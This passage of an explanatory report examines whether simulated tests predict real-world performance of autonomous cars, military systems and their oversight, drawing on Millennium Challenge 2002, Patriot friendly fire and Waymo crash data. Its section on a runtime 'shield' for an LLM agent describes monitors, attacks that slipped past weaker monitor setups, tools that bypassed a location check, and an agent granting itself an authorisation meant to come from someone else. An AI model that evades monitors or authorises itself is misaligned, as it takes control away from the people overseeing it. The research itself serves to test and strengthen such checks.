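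A driverless car that exceeds its authority without stopping could escape the regular reports. On 17 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did so because robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If a robotaxi in commercial service drives through such a zone without crashing or getting stuck, the new rules produce a record only if a police officer sees it and issues a notice. The DMV can demand information about an incident only after hearing of it.

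It is also uncertain how much of this the public will see, because the sections that create the new reports require companies to send them to the department but do not mention publication.

### The missing comparison

California's disengagement reports can't be used on their own to check a simulator's forecast of how often people have to intervene, because they have never included results from simulation. In 2019, for example, Aurora was running more than 750,000 simulated tests a day, but the state's figures covered only the 13,429 autonomous test miles the company's cars drove on public roads that year.

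For a proper comparison, the company would have to record its forecast before the road test, for the same software version and routes. It would have to apply one definition of a necessary takeover to both the forecast and the road test, and include the takeovers it later judged unnecessary. The forecast would also need a model of the safety driver, because a simulator that predicts only the car's errors gives h, while the road record gives ha + c. A company that tests on public roads already has most of this data and could publish the two rates side by side without revealing how its software works.

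## How have military exercises departed from their scripts and forecasts?

Armed forces plan, simulate and rehearse a great deal, and some of their results eventually become public. These results may allow a comparison that California's road data do not, between a forecast and what happened. But accounts of the best-known cases often treat three different comparisons as one.

Some cases compare the result that the organisers had planned with the result of free play, in which the opposing side chooses its own actions and may win. A difference shows how far the plan relied on a cooperative opponent. Other cases could compare an exercise with an earlier simulation of the same force in the same conditions, which would come close to measuring the sim-to-real gap, but only if somebody had recorded a forecast beforehand. Real operations can also be compared with what tests, exercises or simulations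 had led people to expect. Results from combat matter most, but combat conditions seldom match those of the test, and nobody can repeat them.

Exercises also differ from real combat because the two sides don't fire live ammunition at each other. Software or an umpire has to decide which vehicles a strike would have destroyed, and that ruling may be wrong.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented case of free play upsetting a planned result is Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August that year. The exercise took two years to develop, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live-force training sites (Zenko, 2015, *Millennium Challenge*).

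According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess whether a joint headquarters could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly. One idea behind the concept was operational net assessment, a pool of intelligence that would help commanders predict how an enemy would react to each American move.

The scenario was set in 2007. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the 350-person Blue team, which represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the 90-person Red team, which represented a Gulf power resembling Iraq or Iran. A control group managed events and could overrule the results.

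Van Riper had reason to be suspicious, because in the previous year's exercise the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue's commander never knew where they were, but the controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. Van Riper complained and was promised that the next exercise would be "a free play and honest exercise". On the eve of Millennium Challenge, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said publicly that Red "has the ability to win here".

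Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles and small boats. By Zenko's account, Red sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. Bell later said that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper estimated that the attack took five or ten minutes.

Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, Van Riper (2002) says the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

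### Was the loss of the fleet realistic?

The organisers had some reason to doubt the result. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing transcript, Kernan explains that the live ships had to stay in permitted training lanes close to the coast. The computers moved the simulated ships to match, so a fleet that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon was in view of the enemy. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' automatic defences because they had begun to fire at airliners and merchant vessels.

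A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare reviewed the exercise's losses. After analysts found that some of Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recalculated. This reduced the losses by one ship, a cruiser. His correction did not account for the fleet's position, so the true losses might have been well below 19, but it does not support a figure of four.

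The optimism in Millennium Challenge therefore came from people overruling the computer models. The models had produced poor results for Blue, and may even have exaggerated how poor they were. The exercise is good evidence that an organisation can get a favourable result by choosing which simulated outcomes to keep, but not that simulations themselves overstate how well the tested systems perform.

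### How the rest of the exercise became a script

On 29 July, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. The controllers told Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived.

In his report, Van Riper rates how much each restriction would distort an assessment of the concepts. The table lists some of the restrictions with the organisers' reasons, as he recorded them.

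| Restriction | Organisers' reason | Van Riper's rating of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Red could not hinder Blue's deployment before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| Red could not start major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander | Significant |
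| The director's orders replaced those of Red's commander | Blue had not yet made a landing possible, and the models had to match live events | Very significant |
| Red's troops surrendered two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

Some of the scripting affected what the exercise was supposed to assess. Blue failed to find Red's commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until his scheduled death on 9 August. Bell's side cited a planned special-forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper said that the intelligence for the raid had come directly from the control group and that staff later connected it to the assessment's database.

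The command eventually conceded in its 752-page final report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. The report's summary also describes Millennium Challenge as "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Both statements can be true if earlier assessments were less realistic, as the episode of the 21 missiles suggests.

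### When is it legitimate to script an outcome?

Kernan argued in his defence that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, and that an experiment needs certain events to occur. His transport aircraft were available for 36 hours. In a real war, a commander who found chemicals on his landing site would wait for them to clear or go elsewhere, but Kernan had neither the time nor a spare training area. According to Nextgov (2002), General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly said that organisers can tinker with an experiment to see what happens, whereas an exercise is closer to free play.

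Zenko also defends the refloating, though he criticizes the exercise as a whole. He points out in Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that a fifth of the forces were taking part in live training, which could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

This defence is sound if the purpose is to practise a procedure. Thousands of troops had travelled to rehearse a landing, and sending them home on the first day would have wasted their time. Similarly, if the delivery company wants supervisors to practise talking to the police, it can script a robot's arrival at a cordon, even if the robot would normally have got lost on the way. It can then report how well the supervisors handled the call, but not how often robots reach cordons safely.

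The defence fails if someone then offers the victory as evidence that the concept works. Suppose that an observer starts with an even chance that it does. With invented figures, Blue would win a free-play exercise 80 per cent of the time if the concept works and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After a Blue victory, the chance that the concept works is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73 per cent

If the controllers step in whenever Blue is about to lose, Blue wins every time, whether or not the concept works. After a victory, the chance that the concept works is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent, which is where the observer started. If the controllers rescue Blue from half of its defeats, Blue wins 90 per cent of the time when the concept works and 65 per cent when it doesn't, so a victory raises the chance only to 58 per cent. The cost and realism of the exercise don't affect this calculation.

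The early defeat was the most informative event of the three weeks because the controllers had not arranged it. Operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue see everything, but the staff who relied on it did not see the attack coming. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment for Kernan, said at the briefing that the assessment had "obviously" failed in that respect. Bell had sensed the danger, apparently from talking to other commanders.

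The command's claims afterwards were also more modest than critics often suggest. At the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and operational net assessment was not one of them. Zenko, however, writes that officials told the press that every major concept had been validated. The exercise did lead to some negative findings, but its analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations, a definition that did not include rejecting the concept.

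### The war game before Midway

People often compare Millennium Challenge with the war game Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, Japan lost several carriers in the game, the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, and the Americans then sank the carriers in the battle.

This popular story may be inaccurate. It comes largely from a post-war book by two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, and historians have found other parts of Fuchida's account unreliable. In the book, an admiral reduced the number of hits that an umpire had awarded after rolling dice. He may have wanted to protect the plan, or he may have thought the roll had given the attackers too many hits.

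The battle doesn't settle which it was. The attackers in the game were bombers based on Midway, but in the battle, planes from Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers sank all four. The game's losses resembled the real ones but had a different cause. The anecdote has also survived because Japan lost, and people rarely retell cases in which umpires overruled a game and turned out to be right.

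### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the case most directly relevant to authority over automation, US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

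This compares real operations with the assumptions behind the Army's testing and training. No simulated forecast of Patriot's friendly-fire losses appears to be public, so outsiders cannot calculate how wrong any forecast was.

A Patriot battery can classify a target and engage it with very little human involvement. A task force that reviewed the system's performance reported that its operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software (Defense Science Board, 2005). This makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when crews have only seconds to decide and will lose what they are defending if they hesitate over each missile.

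Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the whole invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system's authority was suited to heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews' account of the board's findings, the system had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the losses, and the troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets.

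The change in the mix of targets is easy to underestimate. If e is the chance that Patriots shoot down a friendly aircraft on a given sortie, N the number of friendly sorties and M the number of enemy missiles shot down, then the share of friendly aircraft among all the targets destroyed is

eN / (eN + M)

Two losses in 41,000 sorties give an error rate, e, of about one in 20,500, even though two of the 11 targets that Patriots destroyed, or 18 per cent, were friendly. In a test with nine missiles and nine friendly aircraft, that value of e would produce a mistake about once in 2,300 repetitions, so the testers would almost certainly have seen a perfect score.

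This calculation treats all sorties alike, but many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several, so the chance of a mistake per encounter is unknown. Mistakes also become more likely when a particular fault coincides with a particular flight path. Even so, a test with so few friendly aircraft would probably have given no warning.

### What the Army already knew

Training exercises had already exposed one of the weaknesses, but the Army had not acted on the results. Aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering an electronic challenge, and this worked badly in Iraq. The board found that this was "not exactly a surprise", because exercises had shown the same fault. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that it "remains puzzled" about why the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

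Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot's automatic mode sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Those results did not reach the training and procedures of the crews, who had little reason to doubt what their screens showed.

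He also argues that automation had changed the crew's job without changing how the Army prepared people for it. Operators now supervised a machine that usually worked, which easily makes people complacent. To overrule it within seconds, they need to understand in depth how it produces its results and where it tends to go wrong. But Army training relied heavily on rehearsed drills, and a crew could become fast and accurate at a drill, and pass every evaluation based on it, without learning to recognise a false target.

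If nearly every target on the screen in a scripted drill is a real threat, trusting the software is nearly always right. A crew that never questions the software then gets top marks, and its results look the same as those of a crew that checked the evidence and agreed.

The board wanted more operator involvement and control, which Hawley's analysis suggests is necessary but not enough. A veto helps only if crews have some independent information to base it on, and the board found that the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other battlefield sensors. More human involvement also carries a risk, because a pause that saves a friendly aircraft could let a missile through. The right balance depends on how many of each are in the sky.

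Explanations of the Patriot losses differ in emphasis. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's report, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the losses as one of four cases to support a theory that military accidents can start much earlier, in how armed forces buy systems and develop their software. Another case is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain. In its review, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. If the theory is right, better drills would come too late to fix some of the problems.

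The board called Patriot's performance a "substantial success", and the record supports that for missile defence. But success against missiles did not establish that the same degree of automation was safe around friendly aircraft.

### Combined Resolve, 2026

Combined Resolve, a more recent exercise held in Germany in April and May 2026, again set free play against a planned course of events. It involved about 3,500 American personnel, mostly from an armoured brigade based in Texas. Drone operators from a Ukrainian regiment joined the opposing force. *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which US officials said the brigade was effectively eliminated, despite having equipment to jam and counter drones.

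Neither the Journal's report, as other outlets relay it, nor the Army's public statements include a simulated forecast of how the brigade would do, so the result can't show that a simulation was too optimistic. The result also concerns a brigade's survival, not oversight of an autonomous system. It does show what happened when people with recent combat experience chose the opponent's moves.

According to a Ukrainian retelling of the report, *Українські дрони «знищили» американську бригаду на навчаннях у Німеччині* (2026), the organisers repeatedly returned destroyed vehicles to play as new units because the exercise would otherwise have stopped. Refloating the ships in Millennium Challenge was the same practice. It did no harm here because the organisers kept the original result, nobody used the revived vehicles to argue that the brigade had survived, and the opponent could still destroy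 them again.

The revived units then had a chance to learn, and American performance improved over the two weeks as the troops changed how they hid, spread out and used jamming. Free play exists largely to allow this learning, since a unit that faces the same scripted attack every day can only learn to beat that attack.

It is hard to tell how much the brigade improved. According to the Ukrainian account, the drone operators later joined the American side in its attack, and the Americans did noticeably better with their help. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from these highly skilled operators changing sides. To measure the brigade's own improvement, the organisers would have needed to let it face the original opponent again at the end.

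ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026) describes a later exercise in Germany, in August and September, in which about a dozen Ukrainian personnel advised American troops. An Army official said leaders still had to decide how to organise ground forces for drone warfare, rather than adding drones to existing units.

### Project Convergence, 2026

From 20 to 29 July 2026, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. They faced a resident American regiment that specialises in playing the enemy. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* quotes no forecast of how the equipment would perform. One participant, Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British brigade, said that a trained opponent with freedom to act made the exercise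 more demanding than a scripted simulation. Her view, like Woods's similar remarks, is based on experience rather than measurement.

The desert caused at least as much trouble as the opponent. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026). The heat also forced an Anduril drone to land when it was supposed to stay in the air continuously, and drones lost their signal behind mountains.

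An Anduril spokesperson confirmed the overheating and said the company had tested the drone in hot and cold conditions before the exercise. This is the closest the exercise comes to comparing an earlier test with performance in the field. The company has not published the temperatures, flight times or pass marks of those tests. The tests may have been too mild, or they may have been fair and the drone then spent hours on hot ground between flights.

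The same equipment problems limited what anyone could learn about governance. To save batteries and avoid losing drones, soldiers flew them only in set periods, for at most half of their maximum flight time, and without full autonomy or any help from AI. Because a person was making the decisions for those drones, the exercise could not show whether software would stay within its authority. An Army spokesperson said the aim was to let particular units try out drones in limited engagements, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons.

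In one incident that did concern authority, five small drones flying as a group had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered the same airspace. This was the correct response, but the officials missed the demonstration they had come to see. Someone writing a test for a drone swarm might well include jamming, wind and a lost signal, but would probably not think to include helicopters bringing officials to watch.

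Other equipment did well. A Shadow drone kept its connection while the opposing force tried to jam it, and one officer said that new data-sharing tools had cut by two-thirds the time he needed to plan and communicate a mission. Press reports of exercises tend to focus on what went wrong, so the faults they report can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said one purpose of the exercise was to check the claims of companies that sell to the Army. One reported disagreement shows how hard this is without an agreed forecast. Soldiers waited ten minutes for a drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions to take off after its batteries had finally charged. The company's founder later said it normally takes less than three. He suggested that the delay could have come from untrained soldiers, another company's communications equipment or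 worn batteries, since the drones were more than three years old. He may be right, but the Army will often have to use old batteries and newly trained soldiers, and he did not say under what conditions his three-minute figure applied.

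## When do simulated results hold up in the field?

No one published forecasts for the military exercises, so they can't show whether any simulation was right. Research on driving offers better comparisons, and some of them favour simulation.

### One small car, four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four ways of testing the same driving software, using a model car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of both. In the software-only test, a simulator supplied all the sensor data and moved a simulated car. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the model car drove round the real track, but the software still received simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality test, the software received data from the car's real camera and depth sensor, with virtual obstacles inserted. In the last test,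 the car, track, sensor data and obstacles were all real.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The camera system is a neural network that turns images directly into driving commands. It was trained on 50 laps of one room. The modular system detects obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path round them and follows it. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight stretches. On the hard course, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a room that was not in the camera system's training data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

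| Failed runs | Real track | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, both systems | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hard course, camera system | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera system | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

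The car failed 7 of 29 runs on the real tracks and 5 of 29 in the software-only simulation. The simulation missed all seven real failures, and its own five all came in runs where the real car did not fail. Comparing only the totals would hide this mismatch and might make the simulation seem fairly accurate.

The same simulator underestimated the camera system's performance on the hard course and overestimated it in the new room. It probably underestimated performance because its images differed a lot from the real images used to train the network. The simulated images also hid much of what made the new room look unfamiliar. On the hard course, the simulator reversed the ranking of the two systems, so it lacked even relative validity.

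The researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles to find out why it had failed. It then completed all eight real runs, so the problem lay in detecting obstacles, not in planning or steering. A real car with simulated sensors nearly eliminated the errors in how the car moved but reproduced only some of the failures. Mixed reality did much better because the sensor noise was real.

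These results come from a small number of runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail on the real track and in simulation, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that all four failures in 16 runs happened on the real track. The exact match in mixed reality also involved some luck, since a system that fails half the time would fail exactly four of eight runs only about 27 per cent of the time. The simulator's graphics were also not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

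### Waymo's forecast about fatal crashes

Waymo published something close to a forecast in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), which simulated what its software would have done in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Outside engineers reconstructed the crashes from police records and other evidence, without knowing who would use their work or why. The final set of 72 crashes excluded those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

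The researchers replaced one driver at a time with the software. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane or waiting for a gap in traffic. In the other 39 simulations, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82 per cent) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

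Waymo's cars have since driven enough to allow a comparison. The table covers the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the roughly 32 per cent that people never report to the police.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at human rates | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
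|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human rates.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles,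 so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent.

The institute estimated a 35 per cent reduction for San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of what to count matters more than the statistical intervals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers injury counts because fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

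### How far do the crash rates vindicate the simulation?

The types of crash that the software avoided in simulation are mostly the types that have become rare in service.

| Type of crash | Avoided in the 2021 simulation | Injury crashes in service, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 53 of 57 | 96% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% fewer |
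| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% fewer |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 2 of 5 | 48% fewer |

The match is even closer for rear-end crashes if hitting another vehicle is counted separately from being hit. In the simulation, the software never drove into the vehicle ahead, but it never avoided being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Some of this was predictable without a simulation, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it. Still, a badly wrong simulation would probably not have produced this pattern.

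The percentages themselves are harder to compare. Let a be the share of human drivers' crashes that the software would avoid, B the human crash rate, and n the rate of new crashes that only the software would cause. The reduction in service is then

a − n/B

Reconstructed human crashes can help estimate a but not n, because none of them contains a mistake that only software makes. Across both roles, the software avoided 84 of 91 simulated crashes, or 92 per cent. If it did equally well in ordinary injury crashes, the 82 per cent reduction observed in service would imply new crashes at about a tenth of the human rate. But the two percentages could also differ because the simulation covered fatal crashes and the field data mostly cover milder ones.

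The prediction about fatal crashes remains untested. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and cites the 2021 simulation as evidence instead. That simulation used software from February 2021, which Waymo has since updated. Scanlon and colleagues also warned against reading their results as a full estimate of the software's effect on safety. The field data do support their method and the general direction of their results, and most simulations of governance have less support than that.

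### Why oversight is harder to simulate than a crash

Braking follows known physics, and it is clear whether two vehicles have collided. Scanlon and colleagues could also simplify the least predictable part of the scene, the other driver, by assuming that he did nothing to avoid the crash. Real drivers often brake or swerve, so this assumption usually makes the test harder, and the result is fairly convincing if the software still avoids the crash.

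The equivalent assumption for oversight would be a supervisor who never answers. Simulating that is a good way to check whether a delivery robot stays safe on its own. But it can't support a claim that oversight works 97 per cent of the time, because that depends on people answering and deciding well.

Low crash rates don't prove that governance is reliable in the field either. Waymo's mileage includes the December 2025 blackout, but a car that blocks an ambulance while waiting for an answer doesn't raise the crash rate unless there is a collision.

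### When simulation is too pessimistic

A simulated failure rate can be wrong because the tester chose an unrepresentative mix of scenarios, or because the simulator gets the individual scenarios wrong. Let p(i) be scenario i's share of real use and q(i) its share of the test. Let f(i) be the system's real failure rate in that scenario and s(i) its simulated one. Adding up over all scenarios, including those that the test leaves out,

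simulated rate − real rate = Σ [q(i) − p(i)] f(i) + Σ q(i) [s(i) − f(i)]

The first sum is the error from the choice of scenarios, and the second is the error from modelling. A positive total means the simulation makes the system look worse than it is.

The choice of scenarios alone can raise or lower the reported failure rate. The delivery robot's oversight failed 20 per cent of the time in 1 per cent of situations, and leaving those situations out lowered its reported failure rate from about 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. If they made up half the test, the reported rate would be about 10 per cent, even with a perfect simulator.

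Developers often have good reasons to choose hard cases. Waymo keeps a collection of thousands of situations in which a car would probably have to brake or swerve urgently, because engineers learn more from these than from more driving on quiet streets. The failure rate in such a collection is a poor estimate of the failure rate on an average trip unless someone reweights the results by how often each situation occurs on the road.

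A situation that is hard for people may also be easy for a machine. Many of the Chandler crashes involved a human driver who ran a red light or drifted out of a lane, which Waymo's software seldom does. A test based on human failures can therefore look demanding and still overstate the reliability of a system with different weaknesses.

Simulations can also understate reliability, for instance when a test opponent knows more than real thieves do or when simulated road users never give way. In four of the simulated crashes in Chandler, the other driver turned left across the software's path and the software could only reduce the impact. If two of those drivers had braked in time, the software would have avoided 34 of the 39 crashes in which it was the reacting driver, or 87 per cent instead of 82. Scanlon and colleagues also ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

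The same assumption could distort a simulation of oversight. If simulated pedestrians never step aside, the delivery robot will get stuck and call its supervisor more often than it would on a real pavement. The simulated supervisor will then look overworked, and the company may hire people it doesn't need.

### Trying an action on a copy of the world

Simulation is especially useful for checking the logic of rules. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shield" that sits between an AI agent and its software tools. In the paper's example, an agent planning medical evacuation flights requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo notes and sends the aircraft. No single step looks wrong, but together they put ammunition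 on a protected medical flight.

Before each step, the shield tries it on a copy of its model of the world. Three monitors then check where things would be, what happened earlier and what the documents contain. If the result breaks a rule, the shield refuses the step and leaves the original model unchanged.

The team tested this in 400 simulated missions with a simple planner that had no information about the rules. The planner broke a rule in 77 per cent of missions without the shield and in none with it. With the shield, successful deliveries of medical records fell from 100 to 85 per cent, because in the other missions the planner could not reach any permitted destination.

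Randomly generated missions also exposed a fault that the team's hand-written tests had missed. Two parts of the shield looked up the same authorisation under different names. The hand-written attack included no authorisation, so both look-ups correctly found nothing. The generated missions included valid authorisations, and the shield wrongly refused all 33 legitimate requests of that kind. A fault like this would matter just as much in the field, because the same rule code would run there.

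Simulation also lets researchers compare designs under equal conditions. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same nine attacks against several versions of the shield. With only one monitor, seven attacks succeeded. The best pair of monitors let three through, and all three monitors together, on the strictest setting, let none through. A simpler design that judged each step in isolation let six through and refused a third of the legitimate sequences. These rates show what each monitor adds, but they don't predict how real attackers would fare, because the team wrote the attacks itself.

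Waymo's follow-up study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, compared the company's software with a model of an attentive human driver, using reconstructed crashes from Chandler. Both behaved identically until the conflict began, so any difference came from how they reacted. But the model car's reversed ranking shows that equal conditions don't always make a comparison hold up. A comparison is more likely to hold up when the designs differ in their rules than when they differ in how they interpret sensor data.

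The shield's method also needs an accurate copy of the world. A copy of a computer system can be nearly exact because a medical record, for example, either is on a server or isn't. A delivery robot's copy of the street contains only what the robot has detected or has on its map. If its camera misses the police tape, the tape won't be in the copy, and the shield will let the robot through.

### What does a proof add?

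Simulation samples a system's behaviour, while formal verification proves that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property in every case the model allows. For the delivery robot, the property might be that it never enters a restricted area unless a valid approval for that area has arrived. A program called a model checker can check every reachable combination of states and messages, including approvals that arrive late or in the wrong order. It either confirms the property or produces a sequence of events that violates it.

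A thousand successful independent test runs still leave room for a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. A proof leaves no room for failure, as long as its assumptions hold. The property has to express what people actually want. The model has to match the software and hardware in use, the sensor readings and approvals have to be genuine, and every action has to pass through the check. The proof itself also has to be correct. If A₁ to Aₖ are these assumptions, then

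P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₖ is false)

Even if the proof is flawless, a robot that fails to detect 4 per cent of police cordons may still drive into the ones it misses.

The tests by Kekatos and colleagues show how easily such assumptions fail, although their shield checks actions as they happen rather than proving anything in advance. Three of the agent's tools could put a medical record in a forbidden place without going through the location check. The agent also granted itself an authorisation that was supposed to come from someone else. The rules were right in both cases. The team fixed the problems by extending the location check to all the tools and accepting authorisations only from someone other than the agent.

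The rule language also limits which violations a check can detect. The team checked its timing rules with two existing monitoring programs. One flagged the same six violations as the team's own monitor. The other flagged five, missing an urgent evacuation that broke the one-hour limit, because its rules could describe the order of events but not the time between them. A proof about the order of events would have missed it too.

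### Which governance claims have the same advantages?

The simulations that held up started from real data, such as sensor readings from the model car or police records from Chandler. Their results depended on well-understood mechanisms, and researchers could compare the simulated outcomes with measured ones.

A claim that software applies its rules correctly can have all of these advantages. The simulator can run the real rules and code, the outcome depends on logic rather than physics, and testers can check a log to see which actions went ahead.

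A claim that a robot's rules suit the real world meets fewer of the conditions for simulated results to hold up in the field than a claim about braking does. Incident reports and requests for help provide real situations, though perhaps very few involve police cordons. The outcome can be measured if someone checks where the robot ended up. But nothing like the physics of braking determines whether a police officer's wave means the robot may cross the tape.

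Whether people can use their authority depends partly on things a simulator can calculate, such as how long the queue for help is. It is much harder to predict whether a tired supervisor will interpret a camera image correctly. Even a company with years of field data can't check this part of its simulation unless someone also records whether the supervisor was right.

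## What would turn a simulated governance result into evidence?

Regulators have begun to address this question for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two closely matching texts. UN Regulation No. 185 applies where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as in the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each of these countries decides whether and how to write it into national law, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

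Neither text binds manufacturers yet. Regulation No. 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States will almost certainly not copy the other text into its own regulations, but that the text may still influence American regulators.

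Some older rules on judging the results of virtual tests are already in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes criteria for doing so. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has an annex of principles.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Under the new rules, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

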